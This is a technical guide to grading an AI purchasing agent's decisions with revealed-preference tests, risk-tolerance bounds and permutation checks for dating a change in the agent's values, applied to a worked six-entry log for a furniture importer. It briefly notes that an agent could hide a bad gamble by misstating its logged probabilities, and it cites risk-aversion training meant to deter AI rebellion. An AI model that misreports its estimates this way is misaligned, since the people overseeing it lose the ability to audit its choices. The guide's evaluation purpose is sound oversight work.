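| Houtman-Maks | Largest share of entries that are consistent together | 0.5 | Heavy in the worst case, though Kader notes that integer-programming solvers are usually fast |
| Money pump | Share of spending that a trader could extract | 0.2 | Light for the worst cycle, heavy for the exact average |

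The CCEI can miss a violation. Suppose that in entry 5 the agent had spent $19,000 on 7 A and 6 B. That bundle would have cost exactly $20,000 in entry 3, so entry 3 reveals a weak preference for 8 A and 4 B over it. Entry 5 reveals a strict preference the other way, because 8 A and 4 B would have cost only $16,000. The two choices therefore violate GARP. But even the smallest cut in the budgets breaks the tie in entry 3 and removes the violation, so the CCEI is 1, a perfect score. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability when an experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range. Suppliers quote round numbers, so a grader of business purchases should expect some ties.

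The money pump index detects this violation and measures it as $3,000 out of $39,000, or about 0.08. But if the bundle had cost one dollar more in entry 3, the cycle would not exist and the index would drop to zero. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) proves that no index can both change smoothly with the data and reserve its perfect score for records that an increasing, continuous utility function fits. A grader should therefore test records with GARP directly and use an index only to describe the failures.

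### What a low score means

Studies often describe a buyer with a CCEI of 0.8 as "wasting" 20% of its income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies some goal the buyer could have reached with less money. The goal can't be utility, because no utility function fits the purchases.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the CCEI more carefully. If the CCEI is 0.8, there is a utility function under which the buyer could never have reached the same utility for much less than 80% of what it spent. Under every increasing, continuous utility function, there is at least one purchase where the buyer could have saved about 20% or more. In the log, if the firm values the two bundles equally, the agent twice paid $20,000 when it could have bought an equally good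 bundle for $16,000. If the firm prefers one bundle, buying that one may have been right, but buying the other was then a bigger mistake. Echenique, responding to an earlier version of their note, recommends this wording over describing the result as waste.

Echenique's other objection is more serious for using the index to grade agents. Researchers use the CCEI to rank buyers by how rational they are, and the ranking can be wrong. In one example, two buyers each make ten purchases. The first acts on one set of tastes nine times and on a very different set once, while the second alternates between the two sets. Both have a CCEI of 0.8, because the index depends on the worst cycle and ignores how many cycles there are. The Houtman-Maks index is 0.9 for the first buyer and 0.5 for the second.

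The CCEI can even rise as tastes become less stable. In another of Echenique's examples, a buyer who sometimes splits its money over goods 1 and 2 and sometimes over goods 3 and 4 scores about 0.42. A second buyer sometimes spends nearly everything on good 1 and sometimes nearly everything on good 3. Its spending pattern changes more, but it scores higher, at about 0.5.

The CCEI also depends on prices. Echenique describes a buyer who first spends 98% of its money on one good and then 98% on another. With one pair of price lists the CCEI is about 0.2, but with another pair the same change in tastes produces no contradiction. A grader who compared an agent's CCEI in spring and autumn would therefore partly be comparing the prices in those seasons.

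Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the index, but their reply explains what a single score means and does not justify using scores to rank agents. The CCEI is therefore suitable for measuring how costly the worst contradiction in a record is, but poor for comparing the consistency of different agents or of one agent over time. Echenique advises reporting several indices together.

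### Menus that are not budgets

Most of the furniture importer's decisions are choices among a few freight quotes. A 2017 theorem by Nishimura, Ok and Quah, included in the survey by Dziewulski and colleagues, extends the test to menus of any kind. The grader first picks an ordering that the principal is sure to share, such as cheaper and faster being better. The agent's choice then counts as revealed preferred to everything on the menu, and as strictly revealed preferred to anything that ranks below a menu option in that ordering. The record is consistent with some preference that respects the ordering if and only if no cycle of revealed preferences contains a strict one.

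Suppose that in March the agent chooses a 12-day carrier at $1,900 over a six-day carrier at $2,600. In April the 12-day carrier cuts its price to $1,800, but the agent chooses the six-day carrier, still at $2,600. The two choices contradict each other because the agent switched to the offer it had rejected in March even though the one it had chosen became strictly better.

Without the price cut, the grader could not show a contradiction. An agent that regards the two carriers as equally good may take either one, so the record would contain no strict link. The grader could instead apply the strong axiom of revealed preference, which treats every option the agent passed over as strictly worse. The grader would then find more contradictions, but would also fault an agent for breaking ties differently on different days.

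Goods that come in whole units can create false contradictions. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of a buyer with $3 who buys one A at $3 when B costs $2, and later buys one B at $3 when A costs $2. This violates GARP, but the buyer may be equally happy with one unit of either and have no reason to choose the cheaper one, since the dollar saved would not have bought another unit. *Revealed preference theory for finite choice sets* gives the conditions under which GARP remains valid for finite menus. The problem also disappears if the buyer has another use for the change, as firms almost always do. In entries 3 and 5 the change would have bought two whole units, so the contradiction is real even if the buyer had no other use for the money.

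### Gambles with known probabilities

For gambles, the ordering can be first-order stochastic dominance. Suppose each unit of A had been a ticket that pays a fixed sum if a fair coin lands heads, and each unit of B a ticket that pays the same sum if it lands tails. The agent's purchase in entry 3 would then give it an even chance of eight payments or four. For the same $20,000 it could have bought 6 A and 8 B, which would give an even chance of six payments or eight and so dominate its actual purchase. Entry 3 would therefore be an error on its own, although a single purchase can never violate GARP.

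A stricter test checks whether the agent maximises expected utility. It is easy to run on offers that the agent can only accept or decline, because each decision gives one linear inequality. Accepting the gamble in entry 1, for example, requires u(20,000) + u(−10,000) ≥ 2u(0). A program searches for increasing values of u that satisfy all the inequalities at once. Entries 1, 2 and 6 pass this test, since u can have any increasing shape, including one that climbs steeply above $30,000. They conflict only if the grader assumes a particular shape for u, such as the one implied by a stated risk tolerance.

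Purchases from a budget are harder to test, because each one reveals a preference over infinitely many other bundles. Polisson and colleagues solve this with the Generalized Restriction of Infinite Domains (GRID) method. In their example, there are two states and an agent buys payoffs of (2, 5), (6, 1) and (4, 3) from three budgets. The amounts the agent chose, together with zero, are the numbers from 0 to 6, and the test uses only the 49 bundles that combine two of these numbers. They show that if an expected-utility maximiser could have made the choices on this small grid, one could also have made them from the full budgets. The test therefore reduces to a finite list of linear inequalities, which are satisfied here by utilities of 0, 1, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 for the payoffs 0 to 6. These utilities rise faster from 1 to 2 than from 0 to 1, so this agent could be risk-seeking at low payoffs.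 GRID allows for that, unlike many earlier tests, which assumed risk aversion.

The grader can also compute a version of the CCEI for each requirement. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) calculates one score for fitting some increasing utility function, a second for also respecting stochastic dominance, and a third for expected utility. Each score is at most as high as the one before, and a large drop shows which added requirement the choices break.

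### Gambles with unknown probabilities

Often nobody knows the odds, and the agent has to act on its own estimate. Echenique and Saito found in 2015 how to test whether any fixed estimate, combined with a risk-averse utility function, could explain a set of purchases. Let μ(s) be the agent's probability for state s, xₜ(s) the payoff it bought for that state at entry t, and pₜ(s) the price. An agent that maximises expected utility buys until

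μ(s) u′(xₜ(s)) = λₜ pₜ(s),

where λₜ is again the value of a dollar at entry t. If the agent is risk-averse, u′ is no higher at a larger payoff than at a smaller one.

The grader pairs larger payoffs with smaller ones so that each state and each entry appears as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones. Multiplying the resulting inequalities together cancels the unknown μs and λs and leaves only prices. The grader then divides the price of the larger payoff in each pair by the price of the smaller one, and the product of these ratios must not exceed 1. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) reports that a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser with some fixed beliefs could have made the purchases exactly when every such set of pairs passes this test.

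Suppose A and B are tickets on two events with unknown odds. The agent buys 8 A and 4 B at entry 3's prices, and later spends $15,000 on 7 A and 8 B when both cost $1,000. These choices satisfy GARP because the second bundle would have cost $22,000 at entry 3's prices, more than the $20,000 the agent spent. But pairing 8 A with 7 A, and 8 B with 4 B, gives a product of price ratios of (2,000/1,000) × (1,000/1,000) = 2, above the limit of 1. The agent bought less A and more B after A became cheaper relative to B, which no fixed odds and degree of risk aversion can explain.

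A failure here may still reflect a reasonable policy. Dembo and colleagues describe a buyer of tickets that each pay out in one of three states. One state has a known probability of one third, and the other two have unknown probabilities. The buyer makes two purchases, with the prices for the two unknown states swapped between them. Both times, the buyer buys more of the ticket with known odds than of either other ticket, although one of the others is cheaper. The first purchase makes sense only if one unknown state has a probability below one third, and the second only if the other does. Since the two probabilities must add up to two thirds, no single estimate fits both purchases. But the buyer may just dislike unknown odds, and the choices satisfy GARP. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, found that most of their subjects' choices fit some utility function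 but not expected utility with fixed beliefs. A grader should apply this test only if the principal wants the agent to treat unknown odds like known ones.

### Whether choices alone can be inconsistent

All these tests assume that choices can contradict each other as statements can. The economist Amartya Sen denied this in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). Sen imagines a dinner guest who declines the last apple in a basket out of politeness but would take an apple if there were two. The guest's preference between an apple and nothing reverses when the menu changes, but the guest isn't confused. Sen argues that an observer can call a set of choices inconsistent only by referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or manners.

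An extra option can also give the agent information about the other options. Suppose the importer's agent would rather use a forwarder's standard service than wait a week. Then the forwarder also offers a cheaper service without customs papers, and the agent decides to wait. A test that counts every rejected option as strictly worse would record a contradiction. But the new offer is a reason to trust the forwarder less, and most importers would approve of the agent's change.

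The usual reply is to describe the options more finely, which removes these contradictions. "Taking the last apple" is then a different act from "taking one of two apples", and using a forwarder that offers to skip customs is different from using one that doesn't. But finer descriptions can remove any contradiction. If every option on every menu has its own description, the agent never faces the same option twice, so no record can fail the test.

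The philosopher John Broome proposed distinguishing two options only if they differ in a way that could justify preferring one to the other. Under this rule, choices can still fail the test, but Sen's point still holds because someone has to judge which differences matter. When an agent acts for a principal, the principal can make that judgement, so the grader should take the permitted distinctions from the principal's instructions before running the test.

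Every distinction weakens the test. Andrews recommends checking consistency within one role and one context at a time, because there is little reason to expect the same trade-offs in groceries and in retirement savings. A grader with 200 purchases has 19,900 pairs to compare. Sorting the purchases into ten contexts of 20 leaves 1,900 pairs, which removes more than 90% of the comparisons that could reveal a contradiction.

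Entries 3 and 5 may have an innocent explanation of this kind. GARP allows for a busy season in which the firm needs more of everything, but not for a change in the mix, such as a project that needed service A in the first month and service B in the next. If the firm's records show such a project, the grader should treat the two months as separate contexts and not count the entries as a contradiction. A different date alone should not make a separate context, because a grader who treated "A in March" and "A in June" as different services could never find a contradiction between the two months, and so could never detect a change in the agent's values.

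## The range of risk tolerance implied by accepted and declined risks

Entries 1, 2 and 6 of the log record 50-50 gambles to win some amount or lose half of it, with prizes of $20,000, $30,000 and $60,000. The agent accepted the $20,000 and $60,000 gambles but declined the $30,000 one. None of these choices was dominated, and some increasing utility function fits all three. But the firm told its agent to apply a risk tolerance of $25,000, which is enough to determine which of the three decisions were right.

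### Exponential utility and the certainty equivalent

Decision analysts usually define risk tolerance through the exponential utility function,

u(x) = −e^(−x/T),

where x is a change in money and T is the risk tolerance. Each time the chooser's money rises by T, the value of a further dollar falls to about 37% of what it was. The certainty equivalent of a gamble g, the sure sum that the chooser values as much as the gamble, is

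CE(g) = −T ln E[e^(−g/T)],

where E[ ] denotes an expected value. Entry 1 has an expected value of $5,000. A chooser with a tolerance of $100,000 would value it at about $3,900, and one with a tolerance of $25,000 at about $750. With a tolerance of $10,000, the chooser would pay up to $3,600 to avoid it.

Exponential utility is convenient for a grader because adding w dollars of existing wealth to every outcome multiplies every utility by e^(−w/T), which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose training AI systems to be risk-averse, so that a misaligned one would prefer a modest, likely payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion. They recommend this constant form of risk aversion. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained language models towards a tolerance of $100. They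 list easier scoring as one advantage of constant risk aversion, since the scorer needn't know what the agent already has or expects to receive.

### Where a stated tolerance comes from

The decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed measuring a company's risk tolerance by asking an executive for the largest X at which the company would still accept a 50-50 gamble that wins X or loses half of X. In interviews with top executives, he typically found tolerances of about one-sixth of the book value of the company's equity.

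Bickel (2006), in *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion*, traces that guideline to only three oil and chemical companies, with equity of $1 billion, $6.5 billion and $12 billion and risk tolerances of $150 million, $1 billion and $2 billion. Two of Howard's associates restated the guideline as one-fifth of market value. The two versions roughly agreed in the 1970s, when these companies' shares traded below book value, but they no longer agree. For ExxonMobil in 2005, Bickel gets $18.5 billion from the equity version and $70.4 billion from the market-value version. A third rule, a quarter of the annual exploration budget, gives $241 million, though its originators meant it for an exploration unit rather than a whole company.

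In *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, Smith (2004) argues that all such figures are too low for large companies. Smith imagines a shareholder with a personal tolerance of $100,000 who owns $10,000 of stock in a $10 billion company. This person bears one millionth of the company's gains and losses, so would want it to act with a tolerance of $100 billion. Smith concludes that a company with reasonably diversified shareholders should have a tolerance at least as large as its own value. Executives may give lower figures because their own savings and careers are often tied to the company.

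The firm in the log could have arrived at its $25,000 risk tolerance by applying Howard's guideline to $150,000 of equity. That figure would suit an owner whose entire wealth is in the business and whose personal risk tolerance is one-sixth of it, because Smith's formula would also give $25,000. If diversified investors owned the same firm, Smith's argument would imply a tolerance of $150,000 or more, and the agent would have been right to accept entry 6 and wrong to decline entry 2. The grader can't tell from the log which figure the firm should have chosen, so they have to apply the one it stated. If an agent's choices consistently imply a different tolerance, it is worth asking the principal how they arrived at the stated figure.

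### The break-even tolerance of a gamble

Every gamble that has a positive expected value and some chance of a loss has a break-even tolerance R, at which it is just worth accepting. Its certainty equivalent there is zero, so R solves

E[e^(−g/R)] = 1.

Aumann and Serrano (2007), in *An Economic Index of Riskiness*, prove that exactly one positive R solves E[e^(−g/R)] = 1. With a = 1/R, the expectation E[e^(−ag)] is 1 at a = 0 and falls at first as a rises, because the gamble's expected value is positive. It eventually rises without limit, because the gamble can lose money. The curve is convex, so it crosses 1 only once more. An exponential chooser with a tolerance above R accepts the gamble, and one with a tolerance below R declines it.

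For a 50-50 gamble that wins X or loses X/2, the equation can be solved by hand. Let y = e^(X/2R). Then ½y⁻² + ½y = 1, which rearranges to

y³ − 2y² + 1 = (y − 1)(y² − y − 1) = 0.

The root y = 1 would require an infinite tolerance, so y must be the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. This gives R = X/(2 ln 1.618) ≈ 1.04X. The answer to Howard's question, X, therefore understates an exponential chooser's tolerance by only about 4%.

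Aumann and Serrano wanted a measure of a gamble's riskiness that doesn't depend on who takes it. They required that if the more cautious of two people accepts the riskier of two gambles, the less cautious one must accept the safer gamble. They also required that doubling all the payoffs should double the riskiness. Only R and its multiples meet both conditions. A gamble that first- or second-order dominates another also has a lower R.

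Buying insurance is also evidence of risk tolerance, because the buyer declines the gamble of going uninsured. In one of Aumann and Serrano's examples, a driver pays $100 to cover a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $20,000. Going uninsured has a break-even tolerance of $7,491, so a driver who buys the cover reveals a tolerance no higher than that. For the furniture importer, shipping a $15,000 cargo without the $200 policy has a break-even tolerance of about $26,900. An agent with a stated tolerance of $25,000 is slightly below that, so it should buy the policy.

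### Building the range

An accepted gamble puts a lower bound on the agent's risk tolerance, and a declined one puts an upper bound on it. The implied range runs from the highest break-even tolerance among the gambles the agent accepted to the lowest among those it declined.

| Entry | 50-50 gamble | Choice | Implied tolerance | Certainty equivalent at $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win $20,000 or lose $10,000 | Accepts | At least $20,800 | $750 |
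| 2 | Win $30,000 or lose $15,000 | Declines | At most $31,200 | −$1,500 |
| 6 | Win $60,000 or lose $30,000 | Accepts | At least $62,300 | −$13,300 |

Entries 1 and 2 together imply a tolerance between $20,800 and $31,200. The firm's stated tolerance of $25,000 is inside that range, so both choices were right. A tolerance of $30,000 would fit them too, so the grader can't tell from these two entries whether the agent was applying the firm's figure or one close to it.

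Entry 6 is incompatible with both the stated tolerance and the refusal in entry 2. No tolerance is both below $31,200 and above $62,300, so the implied range for the whole log is empty and the grader can't say what the agent's tolerance is.

An agent's decisions can also be consistent with each other but reflect the wrong risk tolerance. If the agent had accepted all three gambles, the implied range would be everything above $62,300, which is less cautious than the stated tolerance. If it had declined all three, the range would be everything below $20,800, which is too cautious. In either case, the agent may have misunderstood its instructions or applied a different figure throughout, and a clearer instruction may correct the problem. If the range is empty, the grader should instead look for something that changed between the conflicting entries.

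The certainty equivalents show how much each choice mattered. At the firm's stated tolerance, accepting entry 6 was as bad as giving away about $13,300, even though its expected value was $15,000. Wrongly declining entry 1 would have cost the equivalent of only $750. If the firm had stated a range, such as $20,000 to $30,000, the grader could not have faulted either choice in entry 1, because that entry's break-even tolerance is inside the range.

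If an agent logs the lowest price it would have taken for a prospect, the grader can calculate a single figure for its risk tolerance, whereas an acceptance alone gives only a bound. Walls (1990), in *Software Uses Risk Attitude in Prospect Appraisal*, describes two oil companies that own identical drilling prospects, each with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $2 million. One would sell its prospect for $3 million and the other for $2 million. These prices are certainty equivalents and imply risk tolerances of just under $18 million and about $8 million.

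### Choosing between two gambles

Often the agent must choose one of two risky contracts. Suppose contract C has a 20% chance of gaining $100 million and otherwise loses $10 million, while contract D has a 50% chance of gaining $40 million and otherwise loses $16 million. Both have an expected value of $12 million. The break-even tolerance between them solves

0.2e^(−100/T) + 0.8e^(10/T) = 0.5e^(−40/T) + 0.5e^(16/T),

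with T in millions of dollars, which gives about $13.2 million. A chooser with a higher tolerance prefers D, because its payoffs are less spread out. A chooser with a lower tolerance prefers C, because its worst outcome is milder. As tolerance approaches zero, the worst outcome comes to decide everything.

Suppose the agent could also have declined both contracts. Accepting D is better than declining both only at risk tolerances above about $28.4 million, and accepting C only above about $51.5 million. The agent should therefore decline both below $28.4 million and take D above it. No risk-averse agent with exponential utility would take C, so a grader could fault that choice without knowing the principal's tolerance.

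Two gambles can also have more than one break-even tolerance. If C's prize were $105 million, C would be better than D at tolerances below about $13 million and, because its expected value would be $1 million higher, also at tolerances above about $630 million. D would be better in between. An agent that chose C could have a tolerance in either of C's two ranges. A grader's program should compare the certainty equivalents across the whole plausible span of tolerances, because a search that stops at the first break-even tolerance could miss the second range.

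### Questions chosen to narrow the range

King and Robison, whose experiments supplied the evidence on Meyer's test, could choose their gambles, while a grader of past decisions has to use whatever gambles came up. Their questionnaire shows a farmer three income distributions, each with six equally likely outcomes. Preferring the first to the second implies a risk tolerance of at most $10,000, and preferring the second implies one of at least $2,000. The two ranges overlap because the method lets risk aversion vary with income, so no single break-even tolerance separates the two answers. Each answer determines the next question and narrows the range further. An extra question can check consistency, since a farmer who prefers the second distribution to the first, and the first to the third, shouldn't prefer the third to the second.

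King and Robison's results support reporting a range rather than a single figure. A single utility function fitted to each person predicted only 65% of choices correctly, fewer than even the narrowest range did. The farmers' answers also suggest that risk tolerance isn't constant, since most became more risk-averse as income rose from a low level and less risk-averse at higher incomes.

Some gambles hardly narrow the range. One test item that Dhoot and colleagues use offers an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and both options otherwise lose $70,000. At their target tolerance of $100, the first option is right because it is less likely to produce the loss. But anyone with a tolerance below about $41,300 would also choose it, so a correct answer fits tolerances more than 400 times the target. The researchers therefore added gambles close to the target's break-even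 point. They also included items where the cautious option is wrong, since otherwise an agent that always chose the cautious option would get a perfect score. Similarly, a log in which the agent declined every risk sets no lower bound on its tolerance.

### Small stakes and Rabin's argument

Matthew Rabin argued in 2000 that expected utility can't explain caution about small sums without implying absurd caution about large ones. He cites an example by Bengt Hansson, in which a person with exponential utility is indifferent between $7 for sure and an even chance of $21 or nothing. That person would refuse to swap the $7 for any gamble with less than roughly a 40% chance of winning, however large the prize.

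Suppose an agent declines a 50-50 gamble to win $110 or lose $100. Under exponential utility, this implies a risk tolerance of at most about $1,100. But an agent with a tolerance of $1,100 would also decline any 50-50 gamble that could lose more than about $760, even if it could win a billion dollars. Few principals want their agent to be that cautious. If they also don't want it to take the small gamble, exponential utility doesn't describe their preferences.

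According to Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, Cox and Sadiraj reply to Rabin that the problem arises when utility depends on total wealth and disappears when it depends on income. That doesn't help here, because wealth has no effect on choices under exponential utility. Giving up expected utility may not help either. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to many alternatives. A few models avoid the problem, such as the one in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026), in which an agent refuses a small favourable gamble but accepts larger versions of it because the extra weight on losses shrinks as the stakes grow.

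A grader should give small gambles little weight. The $110 gamble has an expected value of $5, so a $5 handling cost would make declining it correct for any agent that isn't risk-seeking. Even without that cost, an agent with a risk tolerance of $25,000 would give up less than $5 by declining. Yet the refusal caps the implied tolerance at $1,100, and with that cap almost no business log would be consistent with any single tolerance. The grader should therefore set a minimum stake or ignore apparent errors that lose only a trivial amount in certainty equivalent.

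### Changes in wealth

Many principals would want their agent to take larger risks as the principal grows richer, which a fixed tolerance doesn't allow. Logarithmic utility, a common alternative, accepts a 50-50 gamble to win X or lose X/2 exactly when the firm's wealth is at least X. Entries 1 and 2 would fit a firm worth between $20,000 and $30,000, and entry 6 would fit one worth $60,000 or more. If the firm's wealth more than doubled before entry 6, the agent may have followed a sensible rule that differed from its instructions. It still exceeded the stated tolerance, which was $25,000 throughout.

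If the firm's wealth didn't change, no risk-averse utility function fits the agent's choices on both entry 2 and entry 6, barring an exact tie. The gamble in entry 2 is exactly half of the one in entry 6. With u(0) = 0, a risk-averse chooser's u(30,000) is at least half of u(60,000), and u(−15,000) is at least half of u(−30,000). So if entry 6 is worth accepting, entry 2 is too. A grader who finds an empty range should look for a pair like this, because it shows that the contradiction doesn't depend on the exponential formula.

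### Other money at risk

A break-even tolerance is calculated for each gamble as if it were the only one. This is harmless when the gambles are independent. Aumann and Serrano show that the sum of two independent gambles has a break-even tolerance between those of the two gambles, so if an agent accepts only independent gambles with break-even tolerances below its limit, their sum is also below the limit.

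Related gambles can mislead the grader in either direction. Suppose the agent accepted entry 1 twice, and the same event decided both gambles. Each acceptance looks right alone, but together they form a single gamble that wins $40,000 or loses $20,000, with a break-even tolerance of about $41,600. At a tolerance of $25,000, the agent should have taken only one. An apparent error may also be a hedge, as entry 4 might have been. If the firm already had a contract that would lose $45,000 if entry 6 won and gain $45,000 if it lost, the contract and entry 6 together would earn the firm exactly $15,000 either way, and the agent would have been right to accept entry 6 at every tolerance. A grader who finds a large error should check what else the principal had at stake on the same event.

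Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) prove in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that when the chooser's other wealth fluctuates enough, even for unrelated reasons, accepting a favourable gamble first-order dominates declining it. The amount of fluctuation needed depends on the gamble's break-even tolerance and on how likely extreme losses are. If the firm's other income followed a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than a bell curve, a standard deviation of about $44,100 would be enough for entry 2. Every principal who prefers more money to less should then accept it. A tolerance of $25,000 implies declining entry 2 when it is judged alone, but an exponential chooser with that tolerance would regard such fluctuations as infinitely bad with or without the gamble. The firm's stated tolerance therefore can't describe its attitude to its total wealth in that situation and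 can only be a rule for judging gambles one at a time.

There is still a good reason to use exponential utility for such a rule. Mu and colleagues cite a result by Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker that anyone who judges gambles separately and has any other kind of risk attitude will sometimes make choices that are dominated when combined.

### Attitudes that exponential utility cannot express

A principal may have preferences that no risk tolerance can capture, such as caring far more about losses than about forgone gains, or wanting never to drop below a cash reserve. Aumann and Serrano give the example of a person who counts each dollar lost as two. This person would accept a gamble with a 7/8 chance of losing $1 and a 1/8 chance of winning $15, but would reject an even chance of winning $5 or losing $3. The accepted gamble has the higher break-even tolerance ($9.20, against $7.70), so the implied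 range is empty even though the person is following a simple rule.

An agent might also treat a 1% risk as if it were 5%. Its refusals would then imply a low risk tolerance even if its attitude to money were what the principal asked for. Baillon and L'Haridon (2020) propose an index of risk aversion that is robust to this kind of distortion. It can be computed from choices without assuming a formula for utility. The index can help a grader describe an agent whose choices don't fit any risk tolerance. But if the principal has stated a tolerance, such an agent has still failed to apply it.

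### The probabilities the grader still needs

With exponential utility, the grader needs only one number from the principal instead of a utility for every monetary outcome. But for each gamble the agent accepted or declined, the grader still needs the probability of every payoff as it stood at the time. A gamble with two payoffs requires one probability. If the agent chose from a menu of ten options with five outcomes each, the grader can show the choice was wrong with the ten probabilities for the chosen option and a single better one, but needs all fifty to show it was right.

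Not all of the logged odds need to be accurate. At a tolerance of $25,000, accepting entry 1 is right if the chance of winning is above 47%, and declining entry 2 is right if the chance is below 54%. A modest error in the logged odds of 50% could reverse either verdict. Accepting entry 6 would be right only if the chance of winning was above 72%, so the grader can judge it a mistake without knowing the odds precisely.

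When the probabilities are in dispute, the grader can compute the weakest bound that each choice supports. Suppose the chance of winning in each of the three entries could be anywhere from 45% to 55%. Accepting entry 1 then implies a risk tolerance of at least $15,900, and declining entry 2 implies one of at most $44,400. Entry 6 implies a tolerance of at least $47,800, which is slightly above the maximum from entry 2, so those two choices still contradict each other.

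Risk tolerance is harder to infer from decisions about rare losses. The importer's break-even tolerance of $26,900 for shipping uninsured assumes that one cargo in a hundred sinks. If the chance were 0.9%, the break-even would be about $20,000, and the agent should skip the insurance. At 1.1%, it would be about $39,700. The grader couldn't tell which probability is right even from hundreds of safe voyages, and so can learn little about the agent's tolerance from a single decision to insure.

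As with dominated choices, an agent that logs its own probabilities can hide an error by misstating them. Entry 6 would have passed if the agent had logged a 75% chance of winning. A grader who relies on the agent's estimates should compare them with how often the events happened across many entries, particularly for the gambles the agent accepted.

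## Telling a change of values from error, and dating it

Entries 3 and 5 of the log contradict each other, and so do entries 2 and 6. The agent's values may have changed in between, or it may have wanted the same things throughout and sometimes slipped, for example by misreading a price. It may also follow a fixed rule that fits no utility function. In entries 3 and 5 it bought more of whichever service cost more, as a buyer might who takes a high price as a sign of quality. An agent that always does this contradicts itself whenever the prices swap, even though its rule hasn't changed.

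Economists have interpreted contradictory purchases both as errors and as changes in taste. In *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, Crawford and Pless (2026) studied a year of shopping by 1,664 Danish households and treated the contradictions as poor decisions, which they estimated wasted almost half of the households' day-to-day budgets. Ian Crawford also co-wrote *Prices versus preferences* (Adams, Blundell and colleagues, 2015), which explained contradictions in British tobacco spending by changes in taste. A contradiction looks the same under either interpretation, so a grader has to look at when the contradictions occur.

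### Consistent before a date and after it

Inconsistencies caused by slips should be scattered through a log, while those caused by a fixed but incoherent rule should recur whenever the same menus return. A lasting change in values leaves choices that are consistent before some date and consistent after it, but that contradict each other when the grader pools the two periods.

The six-entry log shows this pattern if the grader splits it between entries 4 and 5. Each part has one purchase, and the implied risk tolerance is $20,800 to $31,200 in the earlier part and $62,300 or more in the later part. Each part passes GARP, but together they have a CCEI of 0.8, and no single risk tolerance fits both. Entry 4 is a dominated choice wherever the split falls, so the grader sets it aside. On this reading, the agent began to want more of service B and became less cautious at about the same time.

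A split between entries 3 and 4 works as well. The grader can find every workable date from two runs of entries, the longest consistent run from the start of the log and the longest consistent run back from the end. Removing an entry never creates a contradiction, so a binary search finds the end of each run, in about eight checks for a log of 200 entries. Here the first run ends with entry 3 and the last begins with entry 5, so the change came after entry 3 and no later than entry 5. If the two runs leave a gap between them, no single date explains the record.

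The pattern in this log is weak evidence, though, because each part contains only one purchase and so was bound to pass GARP. A grader should estimate how often each part would have passed if the agent had chosen at random, and how often a suitable date would turn up by chance.

### How often chance produces a suitable date

A grader who can choose any date for a change of values can always place it between two contradictory decisions. If the contradiction comes from error and the two decisions fall at random places in a long log, on average about a third of the possible dates lie between them.

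When there are two pairs of entries, such as (3, 5) and (2, 6), a single date must fall between the entries of each pair. Such a date exists in 16 of the 24 possible orders of these four entries. So even if the agent's values never changed and the order was random, there would be such a date two times in three.

For k separate pairs, the chance of a split is 2ᵏ divided by the number of ways to choose k items from 2k. The chance falls faster with k if the entries form two groups of k and every entry in one group contradicts every entry in the other, because only two arrangements of the groups then allow a split.

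| Entries on each side of the date | Chance if each contradicts one entry on the other side | Chance if each contradicts every entry on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 23% | 2.9% |
| 7 | 3.7% | 0.06% |

Real logs fall between these cases, and some entries will be slips that no date can explain. A permutation check handles this:

1. Try every date, count the contradictory pairs that remain within the two parts, and keep the lowest count.
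2. Shuffle the entries into a random order, keeping each choice with its own menu, and find the lowest count again. Repeat this 999 times.
3. Work out the share of all 1,000 orders, including the real one, that do at least as well as the real one.

A share of 1% means chance rarely separates the contradictions this cleanly. Each shuffled log is also split at its own best date, so the check already accounts for trying many dates. *Permutation tests for experimental data* recommends this kind of test as a flexible method that also suits data with a complicated structure.

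Shuffling assumes that any order of choices would be equally likely if the agent's values had not changed. This can fail when prices change. Suppose service A cost more throughout the spring and service B became the more expensive one in June. An agent that always buys more of whichever service costs more would show a perfect split in June, and the check would rate it as highly significant. To guard against this, the grader can look for menus that occur both before and after the apparent change. If the spring prices return in August and the agent goes back to 8 A and 4 B, it has kept its old rule. If it buys 4 A and 12 B, it has come to favour B. The assumption also fails if slips cluster. For example, an agent that stores a misleading note in its memory may repeat the same mistake for weeks.

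The log sometimes records the date of an event that might have changed the agent's values, such as the vendor replacing the underlying model. Testing for a change at that date is a stronger test if the grader commits to the date before looking at the choices. A grader who picks the date afterwards can always find one that separates a single contradictory pair of choices, while a date fixed in advance at the midpoint of a long log separates a randomly placed pair only about half the time.

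### Errors and standing policies

Splitting a log amounts to crediting the agent with a second set of preferences, and with enough sets a grader could explain any record. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, proposes a way to decide when another set is justified. The method picks the number of preferences k that minimises

k + λεₖ,

where εₖ is the number of choices that the best k preferences leave unexplained. The weight λ sets the price of a preference, since each extra one has to explain about 1/λ choices that would otherwise count as errors. Liang proves that a suitable λ recovers the true number with high probability from enough choices, provided that errors are rare, the preferences are few, and they lead to sufficiently different choices. Errors tend to be one-offs, whereas choices that come from a real second preference resemble one another.

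Liang applies this to an earlier study of milk purchases by 500 Danish households. Five preferences were enough to explain every household's purchases, but the fifth accounted for only eight households, so Liang treats that preference as noise. In the six-entry log, one risk-averse preference leaves three choices unexplained (entry 4, either entry 3 or 5, and either entry 2 or 6), while two preferences leave only entry 4 unexplained. Explaining two more choices justifies adding a second preference only if the agent almost never makes mistakes.

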